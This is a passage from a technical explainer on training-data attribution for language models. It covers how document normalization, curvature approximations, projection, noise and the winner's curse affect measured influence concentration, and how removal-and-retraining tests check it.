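The shares that Grosse and colleagues measured, 12 to 52 percent, correspond to log-spreads between about 1.2 and 2.4. Norms alone can't explain that range, because a document's norm is the same for every query, and every query would then have the same top share. The differences between queries must come from the alignments or from how alignment correlates with norm. But norms could still account for much of the concentration shared by all the queries.

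Dividing by the norm can make influence look more or less concentrated, depending on how norms correlate with alignments. Suppose the alignments are all positive, and both norms and alignments have a log-spread of 1. If the two are independent, the scores have a log-spread of 1.41 and the top 1 percent hold 18 percent of the total. Dividing by the norm lowers this to 9 percent. But documents with large gradients may cover many subjects and align poorly with any one query. If the correlation between log norm and log alignment is −0.8, the two partly cancel and the top 1 percent hold only 4.5 percent. Dividing by the norm then raises the share to 9 percent.

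### RelatIF

When influence functions were used as explanations, the top training examples were often outliers or mislabeled, and the same few came up for many different inputs. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) introduced document-side normalization to solve this problem.

The method finds the training example that would change a prediction most if the overall change to the model had to stay within a limit. It has two versions, which define that limit differently.

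- In θ-RelatIF, the parameters may move only a distance δ. An extra weight ε on an example moves them by ε|H⁻¹d|, so the largest weight allowed is δ/|H⁻¹d|. The score is therefore the ordinary influence divided by |H⁻¹d|.
- In ℓ-RelatIF, the limit applies to the expected squared change in the model's log-probabilities. The score is the influence divided by the square root of the example's self-influence, which amounts to dividing by |d̃|.

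Barshan and colleagues tested the idea on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 10,000 test images, they listed the five training images with the most positive influence. Under plain influence, only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places, each appearing about ten times on average. Under RelatIF, about 26,430 different images filled them, each appearing about twice on average. The mean probability that the classifier gave to the listed images' labels rose from 0.51 to 0.93, so the new lists contained far fewer outliers.

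These counts measure how much the lists for different queries overlap, not how concentrated influence is for any one query. The five images on a list could account for 5 percent of the positive influence or 95 percent.

In a second test, Barshan and colleagues removed the top training example for each of 100 handwritten digits and retrained a logistic regression each time. Removing the examples selected by plain influence changed the model's parameters and training losses about ten times as much as removing those selected by RelatIF. The outliers therefore did have large effects in this model, and their scores weren't errors. Dividing by the norm changes what the score measures from total effect to relevance.

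### TrackStar and LoGra

In language models, the highest raw scores may be errors. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, scored all 365 million passages of C4, a web corpus, for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on it. Their method, TrackStar, has four steps:

1. Divide each component of a gradient by its typical size, which the optimizer has already estimated during training.
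2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection.
3. Correct for curvature.
4. Scale both the query vector and the document vector to length 1, so that their product is a cosine.

The researchers tested the method on 5,415 factual prompts, such as one asking which country a college is in. They checked whether a passage supporting the fact was among the method's top ten. They also trained the model for one more step on each top passage and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed.

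| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Product of gradients, norms included | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Cosine of gradients | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar (cosine with curvature correction) | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Without normalization, the top results were often long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. More surprisingly, the last column shows that the passages with the highest raw scores had almost no effect on the answer, even though a raw score is supposed to estimate that effect. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalization removes noise, although its original purpose was to limit a passage's overall effect on the model.

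The test may also favor normalization. Its optimizer, Adafactor, normally caps the size of each update. If the cap applied, most updates were about the same size regardless of the passage's norm, and the test measured something closer to alignment than to raw influence. The cap wouldn't explain why the raw ranking contained so few passages that support the fact.

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) also reports the outlier problem. The researchers scored a billion tokens of web text for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two smaller models, using a compressed form of influence functions called LoGra. Plain influence often ranked outliers with large gradients first, so they switched to ℓ-RelatIF. For Llama and one of the smaller models, most of the top documents then resembled the output in meaning, style or wording. Irrelevant results were more common for the other smaller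 model, Pythia-1.4B. The researchers suggest that this model's outputs were often too incoherent to have informative gradients.

### What document-side normalization loses

Raw scores are in nats, and their sum predicts the effect of removing a group of documents. In the four-document example, the scores of the product list and the long article add up to 0.70, so removing both should lower the completion's log-probability by 0.70 nats. Their alignments add up to 0.03, but this sum doesn't predict any change in the completion's log-probability. A top share of alignments measures how unequal relevance is, and it shouldn't be reported as a share of influence. An alignment can't exceed 1, so a tail exponent fitted to alignments isn't comparable with one fitted to raw scores.

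Short texts also rise in the ranking. A document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If the token gradients have equal norms and are unrelated, the norm of the document's gradient grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If a 4-token text and a 400-token text each contain the same single relevant token, their raw scores are about equal, but the short text has ten times the alignment.

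This appears to happen in practice. Sindlinger and colleagues scored individual sentences with unit-normalized K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC. For factual queries on a model trained on Wikipedia, 22 percent of the top ten results were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," and most of these fragments mentioned a correct entity. The researchers attribute these results to the normalization. Fixed 512-token sequences would avoid the length effect, but their norms would still vary with how well the model predicts them.

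Some long texts still rank high after normalization. For the incorrect answer that "Présent" is in English, one of TrackStar's top three passages is mostly the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages," repeated many times. If each repetition contributes the same weak match, the total match grows in proportion to the text's length, while unrelated parts of the gradient grow only with the square root of the length. The alignment therefore rises with each repetition until the repeated part makes up almost the whole gradient.

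A pipeline that stores the norm and the alignment separately can report concentration for the raw scores and the alignments, as well as the top share of the norms. If the raw scores aren't more concentrated than the norms, the concentration of the scores may have little to do with the query. Another check is to compare the top documents of unrelated queries, as Barshan and colleagues did. If the same documents keep appearing, large norms are a likely reason.

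### How curvature changes the tail

Curvature affects both the norms and the alignments. We can write the score as a sum over the directions in which the curvature matrix stretches or shrinks a gradient without turning it:

s = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ dᵢ / (hᵢ + λ)

Here qᵢ and dᵢ are the components of the two gradients along direction i, hᵢ is the curvature in that direction and λ is the damping constant. The usual approximations estimate hᵢ by the average of dᵢ² over the training data. A direction therefore gets high estimated curvature and little weight if many documents have large gradients along it, and a lot of weight if few do.

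In a hypothetical example, a million documents have gradients with two components. The first is common, perhaps related to punctuation, and equals +1 for half the documents and −1 for the rest. The second is rare, perhaps related to a particular name, and equals 1 for 100 documents and 0 for the rest. The curvature is 1 along the common direction and 0.0001 along the rare one. The query has a value of 1 in both components. The scores leave out the factor 1/N.

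| Estimator | Average score of the 100 documents | Score of an ordinary positive document | Share of the 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curvature | 1 | 1 | 0.02% |
| Curvature with λ = 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Curvature with λ = 0.001 | 909 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Curvature without damping | 10,000 | 1 | 67% |
| Curvature without damping, divided by the document norm | 100 | 1 | 2% |

Curvature correction makes the tail much heavier here, and damping makes it lighter again. The last row shows a drawback of document-side normalization. The 100 documents have large corrected norms because they contain something rare, but dividing by the norm reduces their share just as it would for meaningless outliers.

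Curvature correction can also make a tail lighter. If the rare component were 1,000 instead of 1, its curvature would be 100. Without the correction, the 100 documents would score about 1,000 each and account for 17 percent of the positive influence. With undamped correction, they would score about 10 each and account for 0.2 percent, because their large gradients raise the curvature that divides their scores.

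### Approximations to the curvature

Plain gradient similarity, the first row of the table above, gives the most weight to the directions with the largest gradients. Influence looks diffuse if most documents have similar gradients in those directions, and concentrated if a few outliers dominate.

TrackStar estimates curvature from the autocorrelation of the compressed gradients, which is the matrix of average products between their components. It calculates a separate block of this matrix for each group of layers. It also mixes in a second matrix calculated from the queries, which reduces the weight of the roughly 1,000 components, out of 65,536, that the queries share most strongly. This mixing suppresses documents that merely resemble the prompt template. On a test with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, it raised the proportion of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten from 41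 to 50 percent.

If many documents match the template, suppressing them will probably concentrate the remaining influence on fewer documents. Because of this suppression, a query's top share in this version of TrackStar depends on which other queries the researcher includes in the set, as well as on the query, the model and the corpus.

K-FAC multiplies the same two matrices for each layer as EK-FAC but doesn't correct the result. The product is exact if a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. Suppose an input pattern and an output gradient pattern, each of size 1, always occur together, at 1 percent of tokens. The true curvature along their joint direction is 0.01, but K-FAC gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Without damping, this makes that direction's contribution 100 times too large and can create a heavy tail. EK-FAC reduces such errors by measuring the average squared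 gradient along each of K-FAC's directions. Sindlinger and colleagues found that this correction didn't clearly improve attribution in their experiments, so they used K-FAC.

The result also depends on how much data is used to estimate the curvature. Ruis and colleagues fitted EK-FAC on 100,000 documents. A pattern that occurs in one document in a million has a 90 percent chance of being absent from that sample. If a direction represents only that pattern, its estimated curvature will usually be zero, and the damping constant alone will determine how much influence the few documents with the pattern appear to have.

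### Damping, projection and omitted layers

Choe and colleagues show that damping multiplies each direction's contribution by hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ). In the example with λ = 0.01, this factor is 0.99 for the common direction and about 0.01 for the rare one. A concentration figure can therefore depend strongly on λ, and computing the top share at λ/10, λ and 10λ shows how much it changes.

Projection reduces storage and computation by keeping a limited number of gradient directions, or random mixtures of them. In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LoGra compared almost 6,500 times as many pairs of training and test texts per second as EK-FAC, because it stored the compressed gradients instead of recomputing them. On small models, where the researchers could check the scores by retraining, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

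Projection can remove weak directions completely, whereas damping reduces them gradually. One version of LoGra keeps only the directions with the largest estimated curvature. If such a projection dropped the rare direction in the example, the 100 documents would account for 0.01 percent of the positive influence, the same as their share of the corpus. This version of LoGra was more accurate than a random projection on two image datasets but did relatively poorly on a language model, possibly because the way it chose directions didn't suit that architecture.

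A random projection adds a random error to every score, but it doesn't systematically remove rare directions. Chang and colleagues found that results for their two smaller models mostly stopped improving at around 65,536 dimensions, while results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving. They didn't test more dimensions because the compressed gradients for C4 already took up 87 terabytes. A low-dimensional projection could therefore make concentrated influence look more diffuse in a large model than in a small one.

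Leaving out layers has a less predictable effect. Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues use only the MLP parameters, whereas TrackStar uses all parameters except the token embeddings. When an estimator treats layers as independent, the full score is the sum of the MLP part and the attention part. If both parts are positive for every document, the top share of the full score can't be higher than the larger of the two parts' top shares. Adding attention could therefore raise the measured concentration only if influence is more concentrated through attention than through the MLP layers. This limit doesn't hold when scores can be negative, because the two parts can cancel for some documents and not for others.

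### How far attribution methods agree

*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) examines whether a more accurate curvature estimate improves influence scores and which approximation error harms them most. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, it found that K-FAC and EK-FAC have lower approximation error than plain gradient similarity. Their own comparison of three methods also favored K-FAC over gradient similarity, which was consistently the worst at finding relevant sentences. K-FAC was best for grammar and TrackStar for facts.

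In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods. Four used gradients, and the others used the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 random documents in each case. Methods based on different kinds of information agreed poorly, which is another reason for caution about embedding and word filters.

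Agreement among the gradient methods is harder to interpret. Schoenegger and Roth describe the rank correlation between methods of the same kind as moderate in their abstract, but in their discussion they call it negligible between gradient similarity and a curvature-corrected method. Even so, score differences from one of these two methods predicted well which of two documents the other would rank higher. They take this to mean that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

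A simpler explanation may be that the two methods' rankings are reversed for some queries. The test fits a separate one-variable classifier for each query, and such a classifier can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. An accuracy of 75 percent therefore means that the two methods put about 75 percent of pairs in the same order or about 75 percent in the opposite order, which is a Kendall's rank correlation of about +0.5 or −0.5. If accuracy is high and the average correlation is close to zero, some of the rankings must be reversed. For those queries, the documents that one method ranks as most helpful would be among those the other ranks as most harmful, so the two methods wouldn't be interchangeable for measuring positive influence.

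Two methods can rank training examples identically and still give different levels of concentration. If one method's scores are the squares of the other's, for example, a log-spread of 1 becomes 2, and the top 1 percent share rises from 9 to 37 percent.

None of these studies reports top shares, effective numbers or tail exponents for several estimators on the same corpus. Schoenegger and Roth's 1,000 documents would be too few, since the top 1 percent would contain only ten. Sindlinger and colleagues applied three methods to the same sample of 5 million sentences, which would be large enough, but they measured how many of the top results were relevant rather than how concentrated influence was. The examples here show that a different estimator could greatly change a figure such as 12 to 52 percent, but the size of the change in real models is unknown.

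### Influence concentrated on a few tokens

A high score can also come from a very small part of a document. Because a document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, its score is also a sum of token scores. Grosse and colleagues flagged a sequence as spurious when the L2/L1 ratio of its token scores was above 2/3.

Suppose two sequences of 512 tokens each have a score of 0.1 nats, with no negative token scores. In the first, one token contributes 80 percent of the score and the rest is spread evenly. The ratio is 0.80, so the sequence is flagged. In the second, 100 tokens contribute equally and the ratio is 0.10. The first sequence may contain one very surprising token with a very large gradient that happens to align slightly with the query. Its high score would then reflect the same outlier problem, caused by a token instead of a document.

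But a genuine match may also get most of its useful signal from one token, such as the name of the city on a page that teaches the model a capital. If that token contributes 70 percent of the page's score, the ratio is at least 0.70. The rule may therefore discard more genuine influence for short factual answers than for calculations, where the relevant signal is probably spread over many tokens. A researcher who deletes every flagged sequence could remove the documents that matter most and so make factual influence look more diffuse.

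The rule also misses false matches whose influence is spread over hundreds of tokens, as may happen in the passage that keeps repeating "Sorry, this entry is only available in English." With 200 equal contributions, the ratio is only 0.07, well below the threshold. It is therefore better to treat a high ratio as a reason to read the sequence than to delete it, and to compute the top share both with and without the flagged sequences.

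## Noise in the scores and inflated top ranks

Repeating an attribution with the same method, documents and query but a different random seed gives different scores. A document is more likely to rank first if its random error is positive, so the highest scores are too high on average. The top documents' share of the total score can be too high or too low, because the errors also change the total.

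### Where the random error comes from

| Source | What differs between repetitions | Is it possible to repeat this for one finished model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Initial parameters, data order, dropout | No, it takes a new training run |
| Checkpoint | Which saved state supplies the gradients | Only if the developer saved several |
| Curvature sampling | Documents and sampled labels behind the curvature estimate | Yes |
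| Random projection | Matrix that compresses the gradients | Yes |
| Choice of prompts | Examples that stand for a behavior | Yes |

Differences between training seeds are noise when the goal is to learn how a dataset affects models in general, but not when it is to explain one particular model, as in *MAGIC*.

The training seed can hide the effect of a single example even in tiny datasets. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) compares small image classifiers trained with and without each training image. It uses the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs to test whether the image's average effect on each test image differs from zero. With 150 handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.03 when only the data order varied but 0.33 when the initial parameters varied. With 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, the averages were 0.49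 and 0.69. A well-calibrated test would average 0.5 on pure noise, so 0.69 suggests that the test was too conservative. The comparison still shows that initialization adds more noise than data order.

When a query stands for a behavior such as refusing harmful requests, the choice of prompts affects the ranking. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) ranked 200 fine-tuning examples by their influence on a simple model of refusal, fitted to several thousand prompts. The top 50 examples for two prompt sets had 40 in common, but this overstates the stability because the smaller set was a subsample of about three quarters of the larger one. With sets of 2,000 prompts, the rankings agreed much less.

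*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the error from random projection. The limit is proportional to the product of the square roots of the document's and the query's self-influence, which equal the corrected norms |d̃| and |q̃| when there is no damping. It doesn't depend on the score. In the earlier example of four documents, the garbled product list had a norm of 50 and a score of 0.50, while the page that states the fact had a norm of 2 and a score of 0.20. If the limit is 1 percent of the product of the norms, the error can reach 0.50 for the list, which is its whole score, but only 0.02 for the page.

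Halving this limit requires about four times as many projection dimensions. The number needed also grows with the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions whose curvature exceeds the damping constant. More damping therefore reduces projection noise, but it also suppresses the rare directions that can make influence concentrated.

### The winner's curse

We can write each document's score as

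observed score = true score + error

where the error averages zero over many repetitions. The top score is still too high on average, for the following reasons:

1. In every repetition, the document that ranks first has an observed score at least as high as that of the truly most influential document.
2. Over many repetitions, the errors of the truly most influential document cancel out. The average top score is therefore at least as high as the highest true score.
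3. The document that ranks first can't have a true score above the highest true score. On average, its observed score is therefore at least as high as its own true score, and higher whenever errors can change which document comes first.

This is the winner's curse. The argument doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or that different documents have independent errors.

The size of the overstatement depends on how the true scores vary. If all 5 million documents in a scan have a true score of zero, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest observed score is on average about 5.2 standard deviations above zero. With a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, the top document would appear to have a score of about 0.052, close to the 0.055 that Grosse and colleagues report for the inflation query on their largest model. The real errors may be much smaller, so this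 example only illustrates the scale.

Now suppose the true scores are also normally distributed around zero, with the same standard deviation as the errors. Half the variance of the observed scores is error, so on average half of any observed score is error. In units of that standard deviation, the top observed score is about 7.3, but that document's true score is about 3.7. The highest true score is about 5.2, so another document probably has more influence. In general, the top score is overstated by a factor of 1 plus the ratio of the error variance to the variance of the true scores.

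Noise inflates the top scores less when the true scores are heavy-tailed. An observed score of 10, measured in standard deviations of the error, could be a true score of 9 with an error of +1 or a true score of 11 with an error of −1. If the true scores are normally distributed as above, 9 is about 500 million times as likely as 11, so the error is almost certainly positive. Under a power law with a = 1.1, 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as 11, and the average overstatement is about 2 percent. For an observed score of 100, it is only about 0.02 percent.

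A heavy tail in the observed scores may come from noise if errors grow with a document's gradient norm, which the error bound for random projections allows. The scores at the top of the ranking would then be mostly error.

How steeply the top scores fall can help distinguish noise from real influence. If the scores were only normally distributed noise with the same variance for all 5 million documents, the highest would be only about 1.3 times the hundredth. Under a power law with a = 1.1, it would typically be dozens of times as high. A nearly flat top hundred is consistent with noise, though a group of similar documents could also produce it.

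### Why noise can raise or lower a top share

Noise increases the top scores, but it also increases the sum of the positive scores, because discarding the negative scores leaves mostly positive errors among documents with little influence.

The table below illustrates the effect of adding independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.001 nats to the influence scores of two sets of a million documents. Each set has 25 nats of true influence.

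| True distribution | Top-100 share without noise | Top-100 share with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 documents hold 5 nats, the rest hold 20 | 20% | 1.2% |
| All documents have equal scores | 0.01% | 0.10% |

In the first set, the 100 strong documents still rank at the top with almost the same scores, but the positive total rises from 25 to about 414 nats, so influence looks far more diffuse than it is. In the second set, the noise makes equal documents look unequal. As noise increases, any top share approaches its Gaussian noise baseline, which is 6.7 percent for the top 1 percent of all documents.

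Noise can also change which documents rank at the top without changing the top share. If the true scores and the errors are both normal with equal variance, the observed scores are also normal, and the top 1 percent of documents still appear to hold 6.7 percent of the positive influence. But the documents in the observed top 1 percent hold only 4.7 percent of the true positive influence, because many of them are there by luck. The 6.7 percent figure describes how unequal the scores are, but the 4.7 percent figure matters more to someone who wants to remove or credit influential documents, because it measures the influence of the documents a researcher can identify.

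The net total is 25 nats, give or take 1 nat, in both rows of the table. A positive total of more than 400 nats alongside that net total suggests noise, although real negative influence would also create a gap between the two totals.

### How large the noise is

Several experiments measure how much outputs or scores vary between training runs, but none measures the error in the top scores of a large pretraining scan. The most detailed measurements are from Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, who trained models on random halves of three datasets and repeated each training run with many seeds. For each query, they calculated the retraining noise-to-signal ratio, which is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets after averaging over seeds.

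| Dataset and model | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 image classifier | 300 | 40 | 3.43 |
| QNLI, questions paired with sentences, BERT language model | 400 | 20 | 0.19 |
| WikiText-2, Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 small | 400 | 20 | 0.39 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the seed therefore causes more than three times as much variance in a typical output as changing which half of the data the model trains on. The ratio is probably higher on CIFAR-10 because those models started from random parameters, whereas both language models started from pretrained checkpoints. Pretraining a language model also starts from random parameters, so the two lower ratios may not apply to it.

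These ratios describe the effect of changing half the data. Changing one document has a much smaller effect, but the noise is just as large. If the 4,656 chunks of text in WikiText-2 had additive effects and each caused an equal share of the variance between subsets, the noise variance would be about 1,800 times one chunk's share. Even for a chunk that caused 5 percent of the variance, the ratio would be about 8. Using 3.43, 0.19 or 0.39 in the winner's curse formula would therefore understate the problem for leave-one-out effects.

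Retraining noise also makes attribution methods look less accurate than they are. Averaging over R seeds per subset divides the noise variance by R, so the measured correlation between predicted and actual outputs is the true correlation divided by √(1 + ratio/R). With the usual five seeds, the measured correlation is about 77 percent of the true one on CIFAR-10, 98 percent on QNLI and 96 percent on WikiText-2. Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise variance from as few as two seeds and subtracting it. Their method reproduces the standard five-seed linear datamodeling score with two to five times fewer training runs.

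The researchers estimate the noise in the attribution scores separately. They compute the scores several times with independently trained models, sampled curvature or random projections, and each time add up the scores in each subset of the training data to get a prediction. True influence is the same in two such predictions and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so half the variance of the difference estimates the noise variance of one prediction. Versions of TRAK that used a single model were especially noisy on CIFAR-10, where the researchers needed five repetitions instead of two for a reliable estimate. Because this estimate describes sums over half the data, a researcher interested in top ranks should apply the same subtraction to the scores of individual documents.

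Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show in *F-INE* how much a single training example's score can depend on the order of the data. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the first two examples of the digit 1. One of the two scored high when it came first and much lower when it came later. The examples ranked most influential by influence functions, TRAK and TracIn (which adds up gradient similarity over several checkpoints) also overlapped little across seeds.

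Their own method, f-INE, collects gradient similarities during training for batches with and without a document, then measures how easily one can tell the two sets of values apart. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B three times on instructions that included some biased ones about Joe Biden or abortion. For each example, they divided the standard deviation of its scores across the three runs by the absolute value of their mean. Over the full dataset, this ratio was 64 percent lower on average for f-INE than for LESS, which averages gradient similarities. In the Biden experiment, f-INE also placed over 60 percent of the biased instructions in its top 20 percent, compared with 44 percent for LESS.

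The 64 percent figure is weak evidence about the top ranks because it is an average over the full dataset. Examples whose mean score is close to zero weigh heavily in that average, since dividing by a tiny mean makes the ratio huge. f-INE also adds its own winner's curse, because it tries many thresholds for separating the two sets of values and keeps the result of largest magnitude. With 100 values in each set, a threshold exceeded by 1 value in one set and 5 in the other gives a score of about 0.7. Such a difference can easily arise by chance when the method tries every threshold.

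### Influence on more than the average

All the calculations above define true influence as an average over training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead considers how removing a training example changes the whole distribution of outputs across runs. The example's influence can then be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the distributions with and without it, which is how far one must shift to match the other.

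The choice of measure can change which example ranks first. In a regression with one input variable, removing one point changed the average prediction most. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs, and this point ranked first by Wasserstein distance. The paper's other experiments use handwritten digits and data on the strength of concrete, so they don't show how often this happens in language models.

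Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but still valid. An influence function can predict the change in the distribution of retraining results well, even though it can't predict the result of any single run. Checking such a change directly might take many runs. Suppose a document changes a completion's log-probability by 0.001 nats, and the log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. Detecting the change at two standard errors would take 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it.

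Measuring a distance instead of an average would make concentration harder to estimate from separate retraining runs. A distance can't be negative, so sampling noise gives even documents with no effect a positive distance. These false contributions don't cancel out, so influence looks more diffuse than it is.

### Ranking with one set of runs and measuring with another

The most direct remedy for the winner's curse is to choose the top documents using one set of runs and measure them using another. The table below gives invented scores, in nats, for eight documents. Each column is an average over a separate set of runs.

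| Document | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.090 | +0.050 |
| 2 | +0.070 | +0.075 |
| 3 | +0.060 | +0.010 |
| 4 | +0.030 | +0.040 |
| 5 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
| 6 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| 7 | −0.010 | +0.020 |
| 8 | −0.020 | −0.010 |
| Positive total | 0.280 | 0.240 |

1. Rank the documents by set A. The top three are documents 1, 2 and 3, with a total of 0.220 in set A.
2. Add up the scores of the same documents in set B. The total is only 0.135, because document 3 falls from 0.060 to 0.010.
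3. Swap the sets. The top three by set B are documents 2, 1 and 4, which total 0.165 in set B and 0.190 in set A.
4. Average the two totals that come from the other set. This gives 0.1625 nats, compared with 0.1925 when each set measures its own top three.

The overstatement is therefore about 18 percent. To turn the corrected figure into a share, we need a total. The average positive total, 0.260, is too high on average because it counts positive errors and discards negative ones. Choosing the positive documents in one set and adding up their scores in the other gives 0.220 and 0.270, with an average of 0.245. This total is too low on average because it omits some documents with truly positive scores and includes some with truly negative ones. Dividing 0.1625 by each total gives a corrected share of between 63 and 66 percent, compared with 74 percent before correction.

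When noise dominates the total, the range is much wider. In the million-document example with noise of 0.001 nats, the same method gives a top-100 share between 1.2 and 33 percent. This range includes the true value of 20 percent but is too wide to show whether influence is concentrated. The corrected total for the top documents, 5 nats, is still accurate, and it may be better to report it alone.

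The second set of runs only needs to rescore the top few hundred documents, to estimate their combined influence, and a random sample of the rest, to estimate the total. But the errors in the two sets must be independent. Two sets that use different projections but the same curvature estimate share the curvature error. Errors from neighboring checkpoints aren't independent either, because the checkpoints share most of their training history.

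### Averaging over an ensemble

Averaging the scores from E independent repetitions divides the error variance by E. In the example where true scores and errors have equal variance, the top score is overstated by a factor of 2 with one repetition, 1.5 with two and 1.1 with ten.

The total improves more slowly. The table below shows the noisy top-100 share in the million-document example after averaging. The true share is 20 percent.

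| Repetitions | Positive total (nats) | Top-100 share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 414 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 141 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 56 | 9% |

Even with 100 repetitions, the estimated share is less than half the true value, although a single repetition is enough to identify the right 100 documents. These figures come from averaging each document's scores across repetitions before discarding the negative ones. Calculating a share for each repetition and then averaging the shares would give 1.2 percent regardless of the number of repetitions.

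### Shrinking the scores

A researcher can also reduce each score by the error it probably contains. Tweedie's formula, which Efron presented in 2011 as a remedy for selection bias, estimates the average true score of documents with an observed score of y:

y + σ² · (slope of ln f at y)

Here σ² is the variance of the errors and f is the density of the observed scores. At the top of the ranking, f falls as scores rise, so the formula lowers those scores.

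1. Score the same documents in two independent runs. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates σ².
2. Fit a smooth curve to the logarithm of the density of the scores from one run.
3. At each score, multiply the slope of this curve by σ² and add the result to the score.

If the density follows a power law with tail exponent a, the slope is −(a + 1)/y. Suppose the top score is 0.050 nats and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.005. The corrected score is 0.049 under a power law with a = 1.1, but 0.025 if the true scores are normally distributed around zero with the same standard deviation as the errors. The correction therefore depends heavily on the shape of the tail, and the slope is hardest to estimate at the top, where there are few documents.

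The formula also assumes normal errors with the same variance for every document. If errors grow with gradient norms, applying the formula separately to groups of documents with similar norms is better. The correction can then change the ranking, because it shrinks noisier scores more.

### A null distribution from unrelated queries

A researcher who can't repeat the scoring can compare the real query with others. For example, they can score the same candidate documents for 99 queries on unrelated subjects, with completions of similar length and format. The top shares of these queries form a null distribution, which shows how much concentration the method finds regardless of subject. If the real query's top share is higher than all 99, the p-value is 0.01.

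This comparison includes the effect of documents with unusually large gradients, which a Gaussian baseline ignores. But it may be too strict, because the unrelated queries have genuinely influential documents of their own. If influence is equally concentrated for every query, no query will stand out, even though the concentration is real.

The same scores can show whether a document ranks high regardless of the query. One can subtract the document's average score over the unrelated queries from its score for the query being studied, then divide by the standard deviation of the unrelated scores. But 99 queries are far too few to establish that a single document's score is significant. If a document passes when its score exceeds all 99 unrelated scores, about 1 percent of documents pass by chance, or 50,000 in a scan of 5 million.

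### Errors that every run shares

Averaging over seeds removes random error but not a bias shared by every run. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) makes this distinction for its own method, RISE. RISE compresses gradients at random and uses only the model's final layer, which converts internal states into token predictions. The random compression adds variance that averages out, but leaving out the other layers causes the same error in every run.

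Splitting the runs doesn't solve this problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows why with an example that assumes unlimited data. A model that is too simple for the data makes the same errors on every split. Choosing the option with the highest predicted benefit favors options whose benefit the model overestimates, and a second split produces the same inflated prediction.

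Suppose, for illustration, that the true scores, the shared bias and the random errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Only one third of a high score would then be real, but someone who relied on the correlation between two runs, which would be 0.67, would estimate two thirds. Averaging many runs would raise the real part to one half at most.

Stable scores can therefore be misleading. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues with 150 digits and varying initial parameters, the cosine similarity of gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.33 for leave-one-out effects. The cosine scores were consistently different from zero even where retraining showed no clear effect. Repeating the attribution can't reveal this discrepancy, but changing the training data and checking whether the model's output changes as the scores predict can.

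## Checking concentration by removing documents and retraining

If 100 documents really account for a fifth of the positive influence on an output, a model trained without them should give that output a clearly lower probability. A removal test checks this directly. It also avoids the winner's curse, because errors in the influence scores affect which documents the researcher removes but don't inflate the change measured after retraining.

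### How a removal test works

1. Rank the documents by score, select the top k and add up their scores. The sum is the predicted fall in the completion's log-probability.
2. Train several models on all the data and several without the top k, using different seeds.
3. Average the completion's log-probability over each group of models and subtract.
4. Repeat with k random documents removed, to see how much of the fall comes from simply having less data.
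5. Repeat for several values of k.

Detecting the effect of removing a group takes far fewer runs than detecting the effect of removing one document. In the earlier illustration, detecting one document's effect of 0.001 nats took 20,000 runs of each kind. If the top k documents have a combined effect of 0.05 nats and the variation between runs is the same, eight runs of each kind are enough.

The last step tests concentration. The illustrative table below compares the million-document example with a case where all million documents have equal scores. In both, total influence is 25 nats and the effects of removing documents are additive.

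| Top documents removed | Fall if 100 documents hold 5 nats | Fall if all scores are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.00 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 5.02 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 5.20 | 0.25 |

In the first case, nearly all of the fall comes from removing the first 100 documents, while in the second the fall grows in proportion to k. This difference would be visible even if every score were wrong by the same factor. But the test can't confirm that the top 100 account for 20 percent of the total, because measuring the other 20 nats would mean removing almost the whole corpus.

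A small fall may mean that influence is diffuse, or that the ranking missed the most influential documents. Sampling causes a similar problem, because if the researcher scored only one document in 400, removing the top 100 leaves about 40,000 equally influential documents in the corpus. The models should therefore train only on documents that the researcher has scored.

### Why the change can differ from the sum of the scores

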